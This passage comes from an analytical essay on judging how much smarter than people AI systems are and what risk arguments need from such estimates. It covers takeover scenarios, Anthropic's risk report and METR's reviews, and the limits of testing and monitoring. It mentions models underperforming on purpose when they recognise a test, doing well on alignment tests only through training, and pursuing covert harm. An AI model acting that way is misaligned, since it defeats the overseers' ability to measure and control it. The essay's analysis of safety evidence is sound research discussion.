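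Their argument works best for exam questions whose author has to know the answer. But people can set unsolved mathematical problems without being able to solve them, and in March the leading models failed at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which ordinary people could do. Test-makers can write puzzles like these only while machines have weaknesses that people lack, and this weakness largely disappeared within a year.

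AI models might write the questions instead. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In their opinion, people were still better at this in November 2026. But the researchers might not recognise a test better than their own, because a good question about abilities beyond theirs might look pointless to them.

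## What arguments about AI risk need from an estimate

People who write about the dangers of AI rarely need to know exactly how much smarter than people a machine is. Someone who argues that officials will soon be unable to check an AI adviser's work needs to show only that the adviser is smarter than the officials, by any amount. Someone who argues that AI could overpower humanity needs a lower bound on the gap, because the machine has to be far enough ahead to win. A developer who says that a new model is too weak to cause a catastrophe needs an upper bound, which is the hardest of the three for a weaker judge to establish.

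### How large a lead would win a conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares think a fairly small lead could give a machine a decisive advantage over people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on their book's website, they argue that being strongly superior in only one or two respects might be enough. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered and relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning.

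A lead in technology has been decisive in some conflicts and not in others. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. In 1520, with much the same weapons, they had lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove them out of the city. Norse settlers reached North America with iron weapons around the year 1000 and soon left, partly because of attacks by the local people, according to the sagas.

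The conquest shows that one group can overthrow another without being any smarter. It is weaker evidence that being smarter is enough, because the Spaniards arrived with finished weapons, while a machine would have to use its intelligence to get something comparable. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a smarter mind would do this faster than people could respond. That may be true, but it depends on what the machine has access to as well as how smart it is.

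How large a lead in ability would be decisive also depends on the numbers on each side. In a model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. A force outnumbered ten to one needs fighters 100 times as effective to match the larger force. If the two sides are equal in number, a 10 per cent advantage in effectiveness is enough to win a fight to the finish, with about 30 per cent of the winning force left. A conflict between people and AI might look nothing like this, but a single machine might need an enormous advantage in ability to win, and only a slight one if it could run a million copies of itself.

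Yudkowsky and Soares add that small advantages compound. If one side's resources grow by 20 per cent a year and the other's by 10 per cent, a tie becomes a two-to-one lead after eight years. Eight years is a long time to notice the problem, copy the other side's methods or stop trading with it. If resources grew at those rates every month instead, people would have only eight months to respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the actual lead to be large. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in under an hour. They offer this to illustrate what physics allows, not as a forecast. Today's AI agents are typically only several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.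 The calculation is a good reason to think that machines could think much faster than people, but it doesn't show how soon they will, or how much the extra speed would help.

### Whether intelligence helps with long-range plans

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that greater intelligence would help much less with strategy than with engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They expected AI to surpass people in those technical areas, where someone can judge a piece of work on its own merits. But nobody can be confident that a ten-year plan is good until people have carried it out, and the result depends on many others whose actions are hard to predict. Because the world is chaotic, beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

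Suppose a ten-year plan works only if the planner correctly predicts one event each year. A planner who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten right, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance. The better planner is 18 times as likely to succeed, but still fails about nine times out of ten.

This is a good argument against elaborate plots, but neither planner has to make all ten predictions at the start. If both revise their plans every month, the advantage goes to whoever notices changes sooner and responds better. A faster mind could do both well even in a world it couldn't predict. A machine might win through a long series of short-term successes, at the kinds of work where Barak and Edelman expect it to excel.

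As evidence, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. Society evidently doesn't choose its leaders mainly for their intelligence. However, the scores cover only the human range, and they don't show whether a cleverer chief executive would have done a better job. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest.

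Barak and Edelman's more important point is that people competing with an AI would have AI tools of their own. They imagine one company with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and another run entirely by AI. People could use most of the machine's skills, so the gap that matters is between the machine and people with AI tools. That gap could be much smaller than the one between the machine and people alone.

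Whether AI tools could help people resist a smarter system depends on two things. The tools have to be on the people's side, which would be doubtful if they were copies of that system. A human leader also has to be able to judge their advice. Barak and Edelman's adviser explains each decision in terms the leader can follow, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In chess, a computer may recommend giving up the queen when the simplest explanation is a vast tree of possible replies, and a player who rejected every such move would lose a great deal. Barak and Edelman think business and politics contain few such opportunities. Nobody knows whether they are right, because people who can't follow such plans would have trouble recognising that they had missed one.

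Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is out of date. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. It has since become important to OpenAI and Anthropic, and by September 2026 both had reported slowing it down to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. But current models are still better at work that is easy to grade than at work that takes judgement, which is roughly what Barak and Edelman expected.

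### How fast a lead changes the world

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities.

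Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it on patients. A machine that made the discovery instantly would shorten the process from 12 years to eight, and a machine a thousand times smarter would do no better unless it also changed the testing. But Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, or whether computer simulations could replace part of them.

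In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both were transformative. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, a large capability gap doesn't by itself imply a sudden upheaval, and anyone who forecasts one from the gap alone has left out the slowest steps between a capability and its effects on society.

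This applies more to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A company needs regulators, customers and staff to go along with a new drug, but someone who breaks into a computer network needs nobody's approval. Slow institutions may also be slow to defend themselves. Kapoor and colleagues address this by calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and arguing for a broad set of protections, of which aligning AI with human wishes is only one. Resilience is attractive partly because it depends little on estimating how much smarter the machine is. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether the attacker is slightly or vastly smarter than its staff.

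### A long stage of being slightly ahead

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most worrying if AI's lead becomes large soon after it overtakes people. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, from the blog Second Thoughts, instead predicts a stage lasting years, if not decades, in which AI modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically important tasks. This stage would not necessarily end in an intelligence explosion. People could use the time to practise managing systems that are smarter than they are in some ways but not yet "utterly beyond us".

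The essay's case depends on how ability turns into results. A weaker programmer might produce a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Better plans can also make hard problems easy. In one puzzle, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. Some people work out how far the fly travels by adding an infinite series of ever shorter flights, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet in an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

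Greater intelligence would therefore help most on complex and unfamiliar projects. But much of AI research is routine, and researchers must wait for expensive training runs whose speed depends on hardware. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would make AI research three times as productive or a thousand times. The gain would be closer to three times if progress mostly requires a steady supply of experimental results, and closer to a thousand if researchers constantly miss breakthroughs that existing data would support.

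The same reasoning suggests that the stage could be short for any particular task. If a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the project 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, the worker completes it 90 per cent of the time. A small improvement at each step can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. According to the essay, such jumps can happen, but probably at different times for different tasks.

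It dates from the GPT-4 period, when AI couldn't handle novel problems well, and it suggested that AI might master complex, novel tasks last. Famous open problems in mathematics are about as novel as tasks get, and AI has solved many of them while still making poor choices in ordinary research projects. Ease of checking now seems a better predictor than novelty of what AI will master first. AI may also never go through a stage of being modestly ahead of people at almost everything. It could be far ahead in mathematics and hacking before it can manage a project as well as people do. People would still get practice at supervising smarter systems, but some of those systems might already have a dangerous lead in one field.

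### Reassurance that rests on a model's weakness

A developer arguing that its models are safe may rely on what they can't do, what they are inclined to do, or safeguards that would stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment, which covers models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means being very good at doing harmful things unnoticed. Others are that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

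METR published a review of this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the models' training or to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

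The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed about how well the evidence supported this. If the main reason to think the risk is low is that the models are too weak, that reason no longer holds once they become stronger, even if nothing else about them changes.

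An upper bound may also be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. The review came out about three months after the July date its conclusion applied to. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best models gain three or four points on its capabilities index in that time. A developer who wants an upper bound to stay valid until the next review has to leave a margin for progress as well as for errors in the tests.

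Similar problems arise with AI that does AI research. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from this very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even with extensive private data, outside experts couldn't say with confidence whether the models had crossed it.

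METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. People outside the two organisations therefore have to take much of the case for low risk on trust.

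### Why the upper bound gets weaker

In an argument from weakness, someone usually identifies an ability that a catastrophe would require, tests a model for it, and sees the model fail. They then assume that the model was trying, that better tools would not have changed the result, and that the model couldn't cause the same harm in some other way.

All of this gets harder once the model has overtaken the judge. The model fails fewer tests, so there is less evidence of its weaknesses, and passing a test sets only a lower bound on its ability. Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR had to rely partly on past trends to judge its limits. Trends are useful evidence, but they can't rule out a sudden jump. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that capabilities change suddenly with scale and that covert capabilities are stronger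 than it believes.

Better tools can also change the result a great deal, as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A smarter system may also be better at recognising a test and underperforming on purpose. The difficulty with the last assumption, that the model has no other way to cause the same harm, is perhaps the easiest to miss. A judge can list only the routes to disaster that she can think of, and a much smarter machine might find another. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that it has considered enough of the possible threats, and that claim becomes harder to defend as the gap between the judge's intelligence and the machine's grows.

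### Other evidence that a system is safe

A developer who can no longer argue that a system is too weak to do harm might argue that it wouldn't try. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but remained very worried about later ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists sources of evidence including fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and use, and auditors who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Cotra warns that good results on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the models to do well on them. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months.

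Testing a model's behaviour also has a statistical limit. If the model behaves well in n independent trials, a judge can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without one. The trials would also have to be typical of real use, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass them all and still fail in use.

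Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to get around this by studying the algorithm that a model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. In principle, this could reveal a danger that has never appeared in a trial, and it wouldn't depend on the model being weak. But some of the methods the plan needs don't exist yet.

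Another option is to rely on safeguards that would work even if the system tried to defeat them. Some of these depend on people or weaker models noticing what a stronger model is doing. Studies of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, generally find that supervision becomes less reliable as the gap grows, though some methods recover part of the loss. Monitoring therefore has some of the same weakness as the upper bound it is supposed to replace.

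Safeguards that rest on proof are more promising. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could vastly increase the amount of software with a mathematical proof of its security. If a proof is correct, no attacker, however smart, can break the rules it covers from within the system it describes. But the proof covers nothing else, so a machine might still exploit a hardware fault or, like Vinge's prisoner, persuade a guard to open the door.

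A developer may also carry on after finding that none of this evidence is good enough. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists this change among the criticisms made by Nathan Calvin, who follows AI companies' conduct. He also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.
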